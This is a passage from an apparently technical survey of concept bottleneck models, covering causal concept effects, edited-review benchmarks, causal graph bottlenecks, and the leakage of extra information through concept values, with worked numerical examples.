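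Even when the causal graph is known, correcting a concept in the model is not equivalent to changing it in the world. Suppose $c_1$ causes $c_2$, and the features contain a reading of each concept with noise variance 1. As the Gaussian update showed, learning that $c_1$ is one unit above its estimate should raise the prediction by only about 1.73, because the reading of $c_2$ already reflects part of the effect of $c_1$ on $c_2$. But if someone now raises the real $c_1$ by one unit, $y$ rises by 2.2, because the features describe the object before the change and don't reflect the change's effect.

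### How a model responds when the real object changes

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define a measure of how a real change affects a model's output:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(c_j) = E\big[\hat y(x) \mid do(c_j=1)\big] - E\big[\hat y(x) \mid do(c_j=0)\big].$$

For the swelling model, the causal concept effect is $0.74 - 0.26 = 0.48$. The definition does not require a concept layer, so it applies to any classifier.

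The motivating example is a classifier that recognises bicycles. Cars and bicycles often appear in the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.8, but this classifier has learned to ignore the cars. Editing the cars out would hardly change its output, so the causal concept effect of cars is close to zero. Yet its average output for "bicycle" is much higher on photographs with cars, because those photographs usually contain bicycles.

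To test the measure, Goyal and colleagues drew pictures of a single bar, with its orientation as the class and its colour as the concept. They could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true effect of colour. They compared this effect with the difference between the average outputs for the two colours, and with TCAV, a method that finds a direction for the concept inside the network and measures how sensitive the output is to changes along that direction.

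| Red bars among horizontal / vertical | True effect of recolouring | Difference in averages | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| 98% / 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| 99% / 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

In the first dataset, the network ignored colour. Even a perfect classifier's average prediction would differ by 0.2 between red and green bars, because 60 per cent of red bars are horizontal and 40 per cent of green ones are. The difference of 0.21 therefore comes from the correlation in the data, not from the network using colour. When colour almost determined the class, the network did use it, but both comparison methods overestimated how much.

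Changing one concept in a photograph without changing anything else is usually impossible to do exactly. Goyal and colleagues trained a generative network to produce pairs of images that differ only in the concept. They tested this on pictures of bathrooms and showers into which they had pasted an object. In one strongly biased dataset, the object's true effect on the classifier's output was 0.69. The generated pairs gave an estimate of 0.65, while comparing the average outputs for pictures with and without the object gave 0.84. A variant that redraws an existing picture with the concept flipped gave only 0.35, so the estimate depends heavily on how the images are made. Goyal and colleagues also warn that the generator learns from the same correlated data as the classifier, so it might add cars when it is supposed to add bicycles.

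The definition assumes that one concept can change while the others stay the same, which may be impossible if some concepts exclude each other. The equations generate every concept first and then replace one, so the others don't change even if the replaced one causes them. For the correlated pair above, raising $c_1$ by one unit under these equations would raise a perfect model's prediction by 1, even where the real effect on the target is 2.2.

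### Edited restaurant reviews

Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to make the changes instead of using a generator. Crowdworkers rewrote 2,299 restaurant reviews from the booking website OpenTable, changing one aspect of each review and keeping everything else the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or unmentioned. For example, if a review praised the lobster and the decor but complained about the waiter, the rewrite might criticise the lobster and leave the rest alone. Five people then labelled the aspects of each text, and five rated it from one to five stars.

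Researchers can use the resulting 15,089 texts to measure how an edit changes both a model's output and people's ratings of the text. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, an early language model, to predict the star ratings. The table shows the average change when an aspect goes from negative to positive.

| Aspect | Change in people's ratings | Change in the model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Food | 1.84 | 1.90 |
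| Service | 0.98 | 1.42 |
| Ambiance | 0.93 | 1.27 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.75 |

Abraham and colleagues' conclusion that the model has captured the real effects is fair for food and noise, but the model's response to service is about 45 per cent too large and its response to ambiance about 37 per cent too large. This may be because diners who like the service tend to like the food as well, so the model uses good service to predict a good meal.

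Even the human ratings only measure how readers judge a text in which a crowdworker has held the other aspects fixed, not what would have happened in the restaurant. A diner who had eaten a better lobster might also have judged the waiter less harshly.

CEBaB mainly tests explanation methods. It compares the change each method predicts in the model's output with the actual change between the original and edited reviews. A simple baseline did best overall. It finds a different review with the same aspect values as the edited one, and its prediction is the model's output for that review minus the output for the original. Only two of the other methods matched it on any of the three measures of error.

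The same comparison could test a bottleneck model. A researcher would set the "food" concept to "positive" and check whether the prediction changes as much as it does when the review itself is edited. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (2026) describes causal proxy models, which are trained on edited examples so that interventions inside the proxy imitate the original classifier's response to edited text.

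### Building a causal graph into the model

De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, aim to predict how changing a concept would affect the world rather than just the model's output. They object that a standard bottleneck model treats every concept as a direct cause of the target. If such a model predicts lung cancer from "smoker" and "cough", a user might conclude that suppressing the cough would lower the risk of cancer.

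The C²BM model arranges the concepts and the target in a causal graph, which it obtains in two steps. The first, greedy equivalence search, starts with no connections and keeps adding the one that most improves the fit to the concept labels. When no addition helps, it removes connections in the same way. Some connections remain without a direction because the labels are often not enough to determine which of two concepts is the cause.

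In the second step, the researchers give a language model each of these undirected connections, along with passages from web pages and research abstracts. They ask it ten times whether changing the first concept changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither, and take the most frequent answer.

To make a prediction, the encoder computes a vector for each concept from the image. Concepts without causes in the graph get their values directly from their vectors. Every other concept, and the target, gets a weighted sum of its direct causes:

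$$\hat c_i = \sigma\Big(\sum_{j \in \mathrm{parents}(i)} \theta_{ij}(x)\, \hat c_j\Big).$$

A small network computes the weights $\theta_{ij}(x)$ from the vector for concept $i$, so they differ from image to image. Overwriting a concept changes its effects further down the graph but not its causes.

De Felice and colleagues tested the graph construction on five well-known networks whose true connections are published. The table shows the number of wrong connections. "Flat" refers to a standard bottleneck, in which every concept points only to the target.

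| Network | True connections | Flat | Search only | Search and language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asia (lung disease) | 8 | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| Sachs (proteins in cells) | 17 | 23 | 17 | 7 |
| Insurance (car insurance risk) | 52 | 74 | 19 | 18 |
| Alarm (patient monitoring) | 46 | 78 | 13 | 10 |
| Hailfinder (summer hail) | 66 | 117 | 22 | 22 |

Most of the improvement comes from the search, and the language model could not replace it. When the language model had to build the insurance graph from nothing, it got all 351 pairs of variables wrong, while random guessing would get 117 wrong. The language model helped most with the protein network, but the documents retrieved for that network apparently included the paper that had published it. Without any documents, 12 connections were wrong instead of 7. The language model may also have seen some of these standard networks in its training data.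 Performance on a new medical question, with no published graph to find, could therefore be worse than the results in the table.

C²BM predicts about as accurately as the alternatives. On chest X-rays, it detected a collapsed lung with 80.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 for an ordinary network and 76.7 for the better of two plain bottleneck models. But accuracy is no evidence that the graph is right. In another test, the researchers reversed, removed or added connections at random. Raising the share of altered connections from 5 to 100 per cent reduced accuracy by at most 1.6 percentage points on any of the five networks.

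De Felice and colleagues present this as robustness, which is accurate for prediction. They also prove that the model can approximate any prediction no matter what graph it uses, because the weights come from the image and can compensate for a wrong connection. A hospital could therefore use a C²BM with a badly wrong graph, see excellent accuracy, and discover the problem only after acting on the results of a simulated treatment.

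The benefit was clearest with coloured digits. In the training images, every odd digit was green and the even ones were red or blue. In the test images, the even digits were green. The search connected colour with parity, and the language model removed the connection. This connection was easy to reject because it is common knowledge that a digit's colour doesn't affect whether it is odd or even. Every model did badly on the test images at first, because the encoders had learned the colours. After the researchers entered the true digit, C²BM predicted parity correctly in about 90 per cent of cases and improved more than any other model.

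A second experiment used celebrity photographs and an invented hiring rule. Under the rule, a person is "qualified" if they are attractive or wear both heavy make-up and lipstick, and qualified people with pointy noses should be hired. The researchers fixed "qualified" and measured how much "attractive" still affected hiring. The effect was 0.0 per cent in C²BM, compared with 11.8 to 21.9 per cent in two plain bottleneck models and a stochastic one.

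The zero follows from the design, because the only path from "attractive" to hiring ran through "qualified". It also seems to apply only to changes in concept values inside the model, not to changes in the photographs. The weights in the hiring equation still come from the photograph, so a more attractive face could change the decision even with "qualified" fixed. Showing that the bias has gone would require testing the model on edited faces, much as CEBaB uses edited reviews.

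### When a correction should travel against the arrows

De Felice and colleagues also argue that models that propagate corrections through statistical correlations, such as the stochastic bottleneck model, change concepts because of spurious links. They say C²BM changes only the concepts that the corrected one affects. They are right about hypothetical changes, because a user who asks what would happen if the patient stopped coughing should not see the probability of cancer fall.

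The objection fails for corrections, because a newly observed effect is evidence about its causes. Suppose 10 per cent of patients have a lung disease. Among patients with the disease, 90 per cent have abnormal X-rays and 70 per cent are breathless. Among the others, 5 per cent have abnormal X-rays and 20 per cent are breathless. Before anyone looks at the X-ray, the probability that a patient is breathless is $0.1 \times 0.7 + 0.9 \times 0.2$, or 25 per cent.

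A doctor then reports that the X-ray is abnormal. Out of 1,000 patients, 90 with the disease and 45 without it have abnormal X-rays, so the probability of disease rises to 67 per cent and the probability of breathlessness to 53 per cent. Drawing a shadow on a normal X-ray would not change the patient's chance of having either. Using the X-ray makes the prediction more accurate even though the X-ray doesn't cause breathlessness.

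C²BM can't use a corrected effect to revise its prediction of the cause, because a correction changes only the variables downstream of it in the causal graph. When De Felice and colleagues use the Asia network to predict breathlessness, they discard "X-ray anomalies" because it isn't a direct or indirect cause of breathlessness. Keeping it wouldn't help, since the arrow runs from the disease to the X-ray and correcting the X-ray would leave the predicted disease unchanged.

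The C²BM paper describes a correction as a special case of the do-operator. Treating a correction this way does no harm when the corrected concept has no causes in the graph, because observing its value and setting it then have the same consequences. It also does little harm when the user has already corrected the concept's causes. The paper's test corrected concepts from the top of the graph down, so by the time it reached an effect, there was little left to learn about the effect's causes. C²BM needed fewer corrections than the other models to improve the remaining concepts and the target, and its distinctive advantage was mostly in the concepts.

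Doctors usually work in the opposite order, from symptoms and test results back to the disease. An experiment in that order could favour the stochastic model. The comparison would also be fairer if each image had its own covariance matrix, as the designers of the stochastic model recommend. De Felice and colleagues used one matrix for all images. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which also imposes a graph on the concepts, notes a related restriction, which is that causal models avoid intervening on both a concept and its parent in the graph. But a doctor who has seen both findings should be able to enter both.

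Part of the disagreement comes from the word "spurious", which people use both for links that aren't causal and for links that won't last. The link between the X-ray and breathlessness isn't causal, but it will last as long as the disease produces both. The link between colour and parity existed only because of how the researchers coloured the training digits. Corrections should use only lasting links, whether or not they are causal.

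A causal graph could support questions about both observations and interventions if the software could distinguish them. For an observation such as "I can see that the X-ray is abnormal", the software would keep every arrow and update causes as well as effects. For an intervention such as "suppose the cough stopped", it would delete the arrows into "cough" and update only the effects.

### Asking what would have to change

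In *Counterfactual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Dominici, Giannini and colleagues, 2024), the user names a different outcome, and the model generates a small set of concept changes that would lead to it. In the paper's example, a knee has a narrow joint space and bone spurs, and the model predicts grade 2. Removing the spurs from the concept list leaves the prediction at grade 2. To reach grade 1, the model keeps the spurs and removes the narrowing.

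Such proposals come from a generator trained together with the bottleneck model. The generator takes the model's internal representation of the image, the predicted concepts and class, and the class the user requested. It uses these to sample a second representation close to the first, which it converts into concept values. Across three datasets, 98.5 per cent of the proposals led the model to predict the requested class, compared with 94.3 per cent for the best generator added to an ordinary bottleneck model.

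Training the two parts together also made the model rely less on a misleading concept. In simple drawings where colour was strongly correlated with the class, the causal concept effect of colour was 0.17 for the ordinary bottleneck model and 0.02 for the jointly trained one. Dominici and colleagues attribute the difference to the search for minimal changes, which pushes the label predictor towards the few concepts that decide the class.

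The 98.5 per cent shows that the proposals change the model's prediction, not that they would change the target. For the knee model at the start, "no swelling" would count as a successful way to reach "no arthritis". Yet Dominici and colleagues suggest that users can act on the proposals, such as a loan applicant who learns she should save 10 per cent more each month. That advice can work if the bank uses the model to decide who gets a loan, because the outcome she wants is then the model's output. But saving more would make her more likely to repay only if savings affect repayment and aren't just correlated with it.

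## What happens when the concepts leave out part of what predicts the target?

Suppose fluid in the joint is also a sign of severe arthritis, but nobody labelled it as a concept. A label predictor that receives only the true values of "bone spur" and "joint narrowing" will misgrade some knees that an ordinary network grades correctly. Training penalises these errors, and the model can reduce them by encoding the fluid in its estimates of the existing concepts. For example, if the estimate for "bone spur" is a probability, it counts as correct whenever it is on the right side of 0.5, so the encoder can raise or lower it on that side depending on the fluid.

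### A fair coin inside a concept value

In a made-up dataset, each image shows a concept $c$ and the result $u$ of a fair coin toss that is independent of $c$. The target $y$ equals $u$, but the only named concept is $c$. After joint training, the encoder returns one of four values.

| Concept $c$ | Coin $u$ | Estimate $\hat c$ | Prediction $f(\hat c)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
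| 0 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

Rounding $\hat c$ gives the right concept for every image, and $f$ also gets every coin right, so concept accuracy and task accuracy are both 100 per cent. Now a user overwrites $\hat c$ with the true $c$, which corrects no errors because every rounded estimate was already right. The label predictor then receives 1 for every image with the concept and 0 for every image without it, whichever way the coin landed. Its answer is right for only half of the images in each group, so task accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

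Joint training favors this encoder. Suppose both losses are cross-entropies, which equal $-\ln p$ when the model gives the right answer probability $p$. An encoder that outputs only $c$ can bring the concept loss close to zero, but the target loss stays at $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. The encoder in the table has a concept loss of $-\tfrac12(\ln 0.9 + \ln 0.8)$, or about 0.16, and lets $f$ bring the target loss close to zero. Its total loss is lower when $0.16\lambda < 0.69$, or when $\lambda$ is below about 4.2.

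Raising $\lambda$ doesn't solve the problem. If the encoder returns 0.99 and 0.98 instead of 0.9 and 0.8 at the high end, and 0.02 and 0.01 at the low end, the concept loss is only 0.015, and leakage lowers the total loss until $\lambda$ reaches about 46. The values move closer together, but $f$ can still use them to recover the result of the coin flip as long as it can distinguish them.

### Measuring leakage

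Leakage can concern the other concepts or the target. Let $C_i$ be the true value of concept $i$ and $\hat C_i$ the model's representation of it. Leakage about another concept $j$ means that

$$I(\hat C_i; C_j) > I(C_i; C_j),$$

as when the value for "grey wings" reveals more about the tail than the true wing colour does. Leakage about the target means that

$$I(\hat C_i; Y) > I(C_i; Y).$$

For the coin, the true concept carries no information about the target and the estimate carries 1 bit, which is all there is.

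Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, turn the second inequality into a score between 0 and 1:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat C_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y)}{H(Y)}\right).$$

They average it over the concepts and define a similar score for pairs of concepts. In one test, they compared two models trained on computer-generated pictures of coloured solids, one with $\lambda = 0.1$ and one with $\lambda = 0.01$. Both had 100 per cent accuracy on the concepts and the task. With every concept corrected, the first model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the second fell 67 percentage points short. Both leakage scores were higher for the second model. Across eight datasets, the correlation between the target score and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

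Parisini and colleagues removed a large share of the concepts from five datasets and trained models on each at three values of $\lambda$. The models with missing concepts leaked more in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Raising $\lambda$ reduced leakage only to a minimum above zero, and raising it beyond about 10 often made training worse. Leakage also increased in 7 of 9 comparisons when $f$ was linear but the target depended on the concepts nonlinearly, so a complete set of concepts doesn't rule out leakage.

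Scores for single concepts can miss leakage that is spread over several. Suppose an encoder shifts two concept values slightly, in the same direction for heads and in opposite directions for tails. If each value is equally likely to shift up or down in both cases, neither value alone is informative about the coin, but $f$ can recover it from the pair. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) gives a similar example. Cats and dogs both have fur and a tail, but an encoder can give "fur" a slightly higher probability than "tail" for cats and a slightly lower one for dogs.

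Poor results after corrections don't prove that leakage has occurred, though Parisini and colleagues also treat them as proof. In the earlier example of an encoder that understated the spread of the bone-spur grades, a correction did harm without any leakage because $f$ had learned a different scale.

### Leakage without joint training

In sequential training, the encoder's probabilities can carry information about the target that the true concept values lack, even though the target plays no part in training the encoder. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, using handwritten digits with all the fours and fives removed. The concepts were "is a four" and "is a five", and the task was to decide whether the digit was odd or even. Both concepts are false for every image, so a predictor given their true values can't beat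 guessing, which is right half the time. A label predictor trained on the encoder's probabilities reached 69 per cent accuracy.

This happens because a probability also reflects how much an image resembles the concept. Values of 0.02 and 0.001 both mean "not a four", but the image with the value of 0.02 looks more like one. In this experiment, the value for "is a four" had a correlation of −0.72 with the direction along which the images varied most, and that direction alone was enough to predict whether a digit was odd or even with 86 per cent accuracy. Mahinpei and colleagues therefore warn that a model's estimate of "increased tremors" can help to predict Parkinson's disease even if tremors themselves don't.

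Mahinpei and colleagues also tried meaningless concepts, each of which recorded only which side of a random plane an image's pixel values fell on. With 100 of these concepts, accuracy on the odd-or-even task was 78 per cent using the true yes-or-no labels and 92 per cent using the encoder's probabilities. They take the 78 per cent as a sign that even yes-or-no values can convey more than intended. But by the definitions above, only the 14-point gap is leakage, because the true labels alone are enough to reach 78 per cent.

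Another of their experiments left out a concept that the target depended on. The target was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concept labels for only the first two. Those two labels agree half the time, and then they determine the target. Otherwise the target depends on the third number and can only be guessed, so the best possible accuracy from the two labels is 75 per cent. Their AUC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, is 0.875. A jointly trained bottleneck model with the same two concepts reached an AUC of 0.999. Each of its two concept values also predicted whether the third number was positive, with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance.

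Mahinpei and colleagues then added a third, unlabelled value to the bottleneck to hold the missing concept. The two labelled values now predicted the third number with an AUC of about 0.69, compared with 0.65 in a model that had labels for all three. Most of the extra leakage caused by the missing label therefore seems to have moved to the unlabelled value, though the labelled values still carried some information about the third number.

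They conclude that the free value doesn't reliably represent the missing concept, because its AUC for that concept averaged 0.4, with a spread of 0.4 between runs. But nothing determines whether a high free value means "positive" or "negative", so an AUC near 0 is as informative as one near 1. The average could also be 0.4 if the free value captured the concept well in most runs but with its direction reversed in about half of them.

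Concept whitening, a method that makes the internal values uncorrelated, didn't stop leakage either. Uncorrelated values can still carry information about one another, and Mahinpei and colleagues could predict each of their concepts from the values assigned to the others.

### Passing only yes or no

Havasi and colleagues block leakage by giving $f$ only zeros and ones. Their "hard" model trains $f$ on the true labels and averages its predictions over the concept lists that the encoder considers possible:

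$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\, p(y \mid c).$$

For the coin, $f$ learns that heads is equally likely whether $c$ is 0 or 1. Its accuracy is 50 per cent before and after a correction, so corrections do no harm, but its predictions are no better than guessing.

Hard concepts have another weakness when the encoder treats the concepts as independent. If an animal has either fur or scales and the encoder gives each a probability of one half, a quarter of the possible lists contain both and another quarter contain neither. The remedy is the sequential design that already served as a comparison for the stochastic model:

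$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_k p(c_k \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{k-1}).$$

A user may correct a concept late in the sequence, so the correction needs a way to affect the concepts before it. The model samples whole lists of concepts with the user's value inserted, then weights each list by the probability it assigned to that value after the earlier concepts in the list. If the user confirms that scales are present, lists that began with fur get almost no weight.

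On the bird photographs, Havasi and colleagues counted how often a model got all 112 concepts right at once.

| Model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities, joint training, $\lambda = 0.01$ | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Probabilities, joint training, $\lambda = 0.1$ | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Hard concepts | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard concepts, predicted in sequence | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The first row is a severe case of leakage, since the model identifies most species but gets at least one concept wrong in almost every photograph. The last row is less impressive than it looks, because the species-level labels again let a model that recognises the species infer the remaining concepts. That would explain why the two figures are nearly equal. The hard models had a two-layer label predictor while the others had a linear one, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of hard concepts. The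 set of 112 concepts is complete, so these results don't show what happens when concepts are missing.

For that case, Havasi and colleagues add a side channel of yes-or-no values $z$ that nobody has named, 100 of them for the birds. Training maximises

$$\log p(c \mid x) + \log E_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[p(y \mid c, z)\big].$$

Another small network learns to predict $z$ from the concepts alone. A user can substitute its output for the real side channel, so that the prediction depends only on the concepts. Comparing predictions with and without the side channel also gives an estimate of how complete the concepts are:

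$$\text{completeness} = \frac{I(Y; C)}{I(Y; C, X)}.$$

The score is 0 for the coin and 1 for any complete set, such as the bone spur in the opening example of the bright patch.

When concepts were missing, the side channel raised the hard model's accuracy to that of the jointly trained model, and corrections still worked. On hospital records, where the target was an early-warning score based on vital signs, corrections helped as much as in a model trained on every concept. On the bird data, they were weaker only when training had included one or two groups of attributes. The training objective helps to explain why corrections still worked, because it trains the label predictor on the true $c$ together with the side channel, the same combination it receives after a correction.

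The main drawback is longer computing time. Based on the reported time per pass through the data, training on the hospital records took about 8 minutes for the ordinary model and over two and a half hours for the one with the sequence and side channel. On the bird data, the time rose from under an hour to almost five hours.

### Keeping the extra information in the concept vectors

*Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero, 2022) introduced the "present" and "absent" vector design that IntCEM later built on. For the coin, these vectors could be $(1, u)$ and $(0, u)$. A correction then sets the first entry and leaves the coin in the second, so accuracy stays at 100 per cent. Espinosa Zarlenga and Barbiero report that their models match or exceed ordinary networks in accuracy, gain more from corrections than standard bottleneck models and still work when concept labels are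 scarce.

This accuracy may depend little on the concepts. Parisini and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts hardly changed the accuracy of a concept embedding model. In their own tests, the models were more accurate when their vectors contained more information about the target, but not when their concept estimates were better. Stronger training on the concepts also increased the information that each vector contained about the other concepts, whereas in plain bottleneck models it reduces this leakage.

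They also identify a less obvious problem, which they call alignment leakage. Training with corrections rewards an encoder for putting more information about the target into the vector that a true correction will select. Suppose the "present" vector encodes the coin only when the concept is present, and the "absent" vector encodes it only when the concept is absent. Selecting the true vector then gives $f$ the coin and selecting the false one does not, even though the concept is unrelated to the coin.

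Parisini and colleagues found this pattern on the bird dataset and one synthetic dataset, but not on three others. Where it occurs, true concept values improve predictions and false ones worsen them. Researchers who test models with deliberately wrong values take this as a sign that the model really depends on the concepts.

### Training the extra information away

Almudévar and colleagues add a training term with the opposite aim. It pulls the internal value $Z_j$ of each yes-or-no concept toward $+3$ or $-3$, which reduces $I(Z_j; X \mid C_j)$, the information that the value carries about the image beyond the true concept. In the coin example, the four values collapse into two and accuracy falls to 50 per cent.

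To measure the effect, Almudévar and colleagues left some known factors out of the concept set. They then estimated the share of uncertainty about those factors that the model's internal values removed, beyond what the true concepts already removed. MPI3D and Shapes3D are datasets of simple scenes in which the target is an object's shape.

| Images | Leakage, plain model | Leakage, strongest penalty | Accuracy, plain model | Accuracy, strongest penalty |
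|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |

Almudévar and colleagues argue that the loss of accuracy reflects how little information the concepts contain about the target, and so isn't a defect. The penalty removed the omitted factors in the simple scenes, but in the CIFAR-10 photographs it removed almost none of the measured leakage and still lowered accuracy by more than three points.

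The measure also misses leaked information about the target, because it covers only the omitted factors. With a weak penalty on Shapes3D, where the target is shape, measured leakage fell to 2.5 per cent but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Models restricted to the concepts reached only about 30 per cent, so the internal values must still have carried the shape.

The penalty made corrections more effective on CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset. Correcting several concepts sometimes increased the plain model's error, while the penalised models gained the most from corrections when the penalty was weak or medium. The methods hardly differed on the animal photographs in AwA2, where every model had little leakage.

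### The case against leakage

Two of these remedies, hard concepts and the penalty, leave the coin model with 50 per cent accuracy before and after a correction. The other two, side channels and concept embeddings, can keep it at 100 per cent both times, but the named concept then doesn't explain the prediction. Researchers disagree about whether that matters.

Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which those concepts don't cover. If the model encodes signs of spread in its value for grade, a doctor can't tell from the displayed grade why the model recommends a treatment, and correcting the grade may erase the signs of spread. Parisini and colleagues conclude that when the concepts are insufficient and no further labels are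 available, the task isn't suited to a concept-based approach. They also consider concept embedding models a doubtful choice for high-risk uses.

Leakage can also distort explanations of the model as a whole. In the experiment with three numbers, Mahinpei and colleagues found that the label predictor made the first concept look more important than it was, so its learned weights would have misled anyone who read them as a description of the world.

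### The case for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that missing concepts are normal, because nobody can list and label everything that might matter for a future task. A model without leakage then cannot use $I(Y; X \mid C)$, the information about the target that only the features contain. He accepts that some leakage does harm, but argues that researchers should control leakage rather than try to eliminate it.

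His definition of benign leakage splits each concept's representation into two parts. A correction changes the aligned part $\bar C_i$ and leaves the residual part $R_i$ in place. The first condition, sufficiency, requires the residual parts together to supply what the concepts omit:

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The second, localisation, requires the aligned part to hold the concept's own contribution to the prediction:

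$$I(Y; \bar C_i \mid R_i, \hat C_{-i}) \approx I(Y; C_i \mid C_{-i}),$$

where $-i$ means all the concepts except $i$.

The vectors $(1,u)$ and $(0,u)$ meet both conditions, with the coin as the residual. The single values 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 fail the first condition, because a correction replaces the whole value and leaves no residual. A knee model fails the second if its side channel also carries the information about the bone spur that matters for the grade. The aligned part then gives $f$ no new information, so the prediction may not change when the user edits it.

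To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds the target loss that remains after every concept has received its true value:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{int}} = E\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

If corrections are localised, $f$ then works from the true concepts and the residual. With a cross-entropy loss and a flexible enough $f$, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about the target that remains:

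$$H(Y \mid C, R) = H(Y \mid C) - I(Y; R \mid C).$$

The data fix the first term on the right, so the encoder can lower the loss only by increasing the second, which corresponds to sufficiency. In the coin example, $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ can't fall below $\ln 2$ with the single-valued encoder but can reach zero with the vectors.

The proof only assumes localisation. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that localisation arises because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions, and using the value that a correction has just set is simpler than encoding the same concept again elsewhere. In support, he trained a network with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ but no concept loss, setting 22 chosen units to the true concept values during training. The network learned to respond to corrections, and the units' own values predicted their concepts with an average AUC of 80.8 per cent. This result fits his explanation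 but doesn't guarantee localisation in other models. Even together, sufficiency and localisation don't guarantee that correcting only some concepts to their true values will help.

### What the bird test shows

For his main test, Espinosa Zarlenga kept 7 of the 28 groups of bird attributes, which left 22 concepts. He compared an independently trained bottleneck model, which leaks very little, with a hybrid model that had 500 extra unlabelled values and was trained with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$. Both had linear label predictors, so he could also compare the five largest weights for each species.

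| Measure | Hybrid model | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy without corrections | 73.31% | 47.61% |
| Average concept AUC | 93.65% | 93.90% |
| Top-five weights shared with an independent model | 4.31 | 4.45 |

The 4.45 in the last row is for two independent models trained from different random starting points. A hybrid model without $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$ shared only 2.01 of its top five weights with the independent model.

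The results on corrections support his argument. The hybrid model started out far more accurate and, after several corrections, did better than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Leakage therefore doesn't have to make corrections ineffective, although large hybrid models hardly responded to them on this task before he added $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$. Adding the term to a concept embedding model lengthened training by about 10 per cent.

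The remedy requires a model that can keep the extra information after a correction. On AwA2 with only 9 of 85 attributes, jointly trained models with a single probability per concept lost accuracy as corrections began, even with $\mathcal L_{\text{int}}$, because each correction erased information that the target needed. On a set of scene photographs with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, Espinosa Zarlenga also switched off three quarters of the unlabelled values at random during training to keep models from memorising the examples and to push $f$ toward using the concepts.

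The table is weaker evidence about interpretability. Concept AUC measures whether images with a concept receive higher values than images without it. In the coin example every such comparison is correct, so the AUC is 100 per cent even though the concept value also contains the whole answer to an unrelated question. The similar figures for the two bird models show that the displayed concepts are about equally accurate, but not how much of the prediction depends on them. The gap of almost 26 points in species accuracy suggests that the unlabelled values contribute a great deal.

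The shared weights are also less conclusive than they look, because many small weights can matter as much as a few large ones. Suppose five concepts have weights of 1 and the 500 unlabelled values have weights of 0.1, and all of them vary independently by the same amount. The concepts together then add a spread of $\sqrt{5} \times 1$, or about 2.2, to a species' score, and the unlabelled values add $\sqrt{500} \times 0.1$, also about 2.2. Half of the variation in the score would come from values that never appear in the top five. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its input. Concept probabilities can't exceed 1, but the unlabelled values can, so a small weight on one of them can have a large effect.

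The weights do show that the two models rank the named concepts similarly for each species. A user can therefore expect the hybrid model to respond to "black wings" roughly as the independent one does, but can't infer that the wings decided the prediction. To find that out, a researcher could take pairs of photographs with the same concept values, swap the unlabelled values within each pair and count how often the predicted species changes.

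Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when concepts are missing, a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions either, so leakage does no harm in this respect. This conflates explaining the prediction with explaining the target. When $f$ receives only yes-or-no concepts, they fully explain its prediction, however often it is wrong, but they can't fully explain the target. The leaky coin model always predicts correctly, but it displays only a concept that has no bearing on the prediction.

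Whether lower accuracy or a partial explanation is worse depends on the use. Someone sorting bird photographs may prefer 73 per cent accuracy with a partial explanation to 48 per cent with a full one. A doctor deciding whether to overrule a recommendation needs to know when it depends on something other than the displayed findings. With the side channel of Havasi and colleagues, she can check by comparing the prediction with and without the unnamed values. If the two differ, the displayed findings alone don't account for the recommendation.

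## Can a true correction make the prediction worse?

Suppose a model predicts whether a bird's wings and tail are the same colour. Each is either dark or pale, with equal probability and independently of the other. The encoder estimates both colours, and $f$ outputs "same" if the estimates match and "different" if they don't. A faulty camera saves one photograph in ten as a negative, and the encoder gets both colours wrong in those photographs.

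The table follows one of these negatives, a bird with dark wings and a pale tail.

| Stage | Wings | Tail | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | pale | dark | different (right) |
| After correcting the wings | dark | dark | same (wrong) |
| After correcting both | dark | pale | different (right) |

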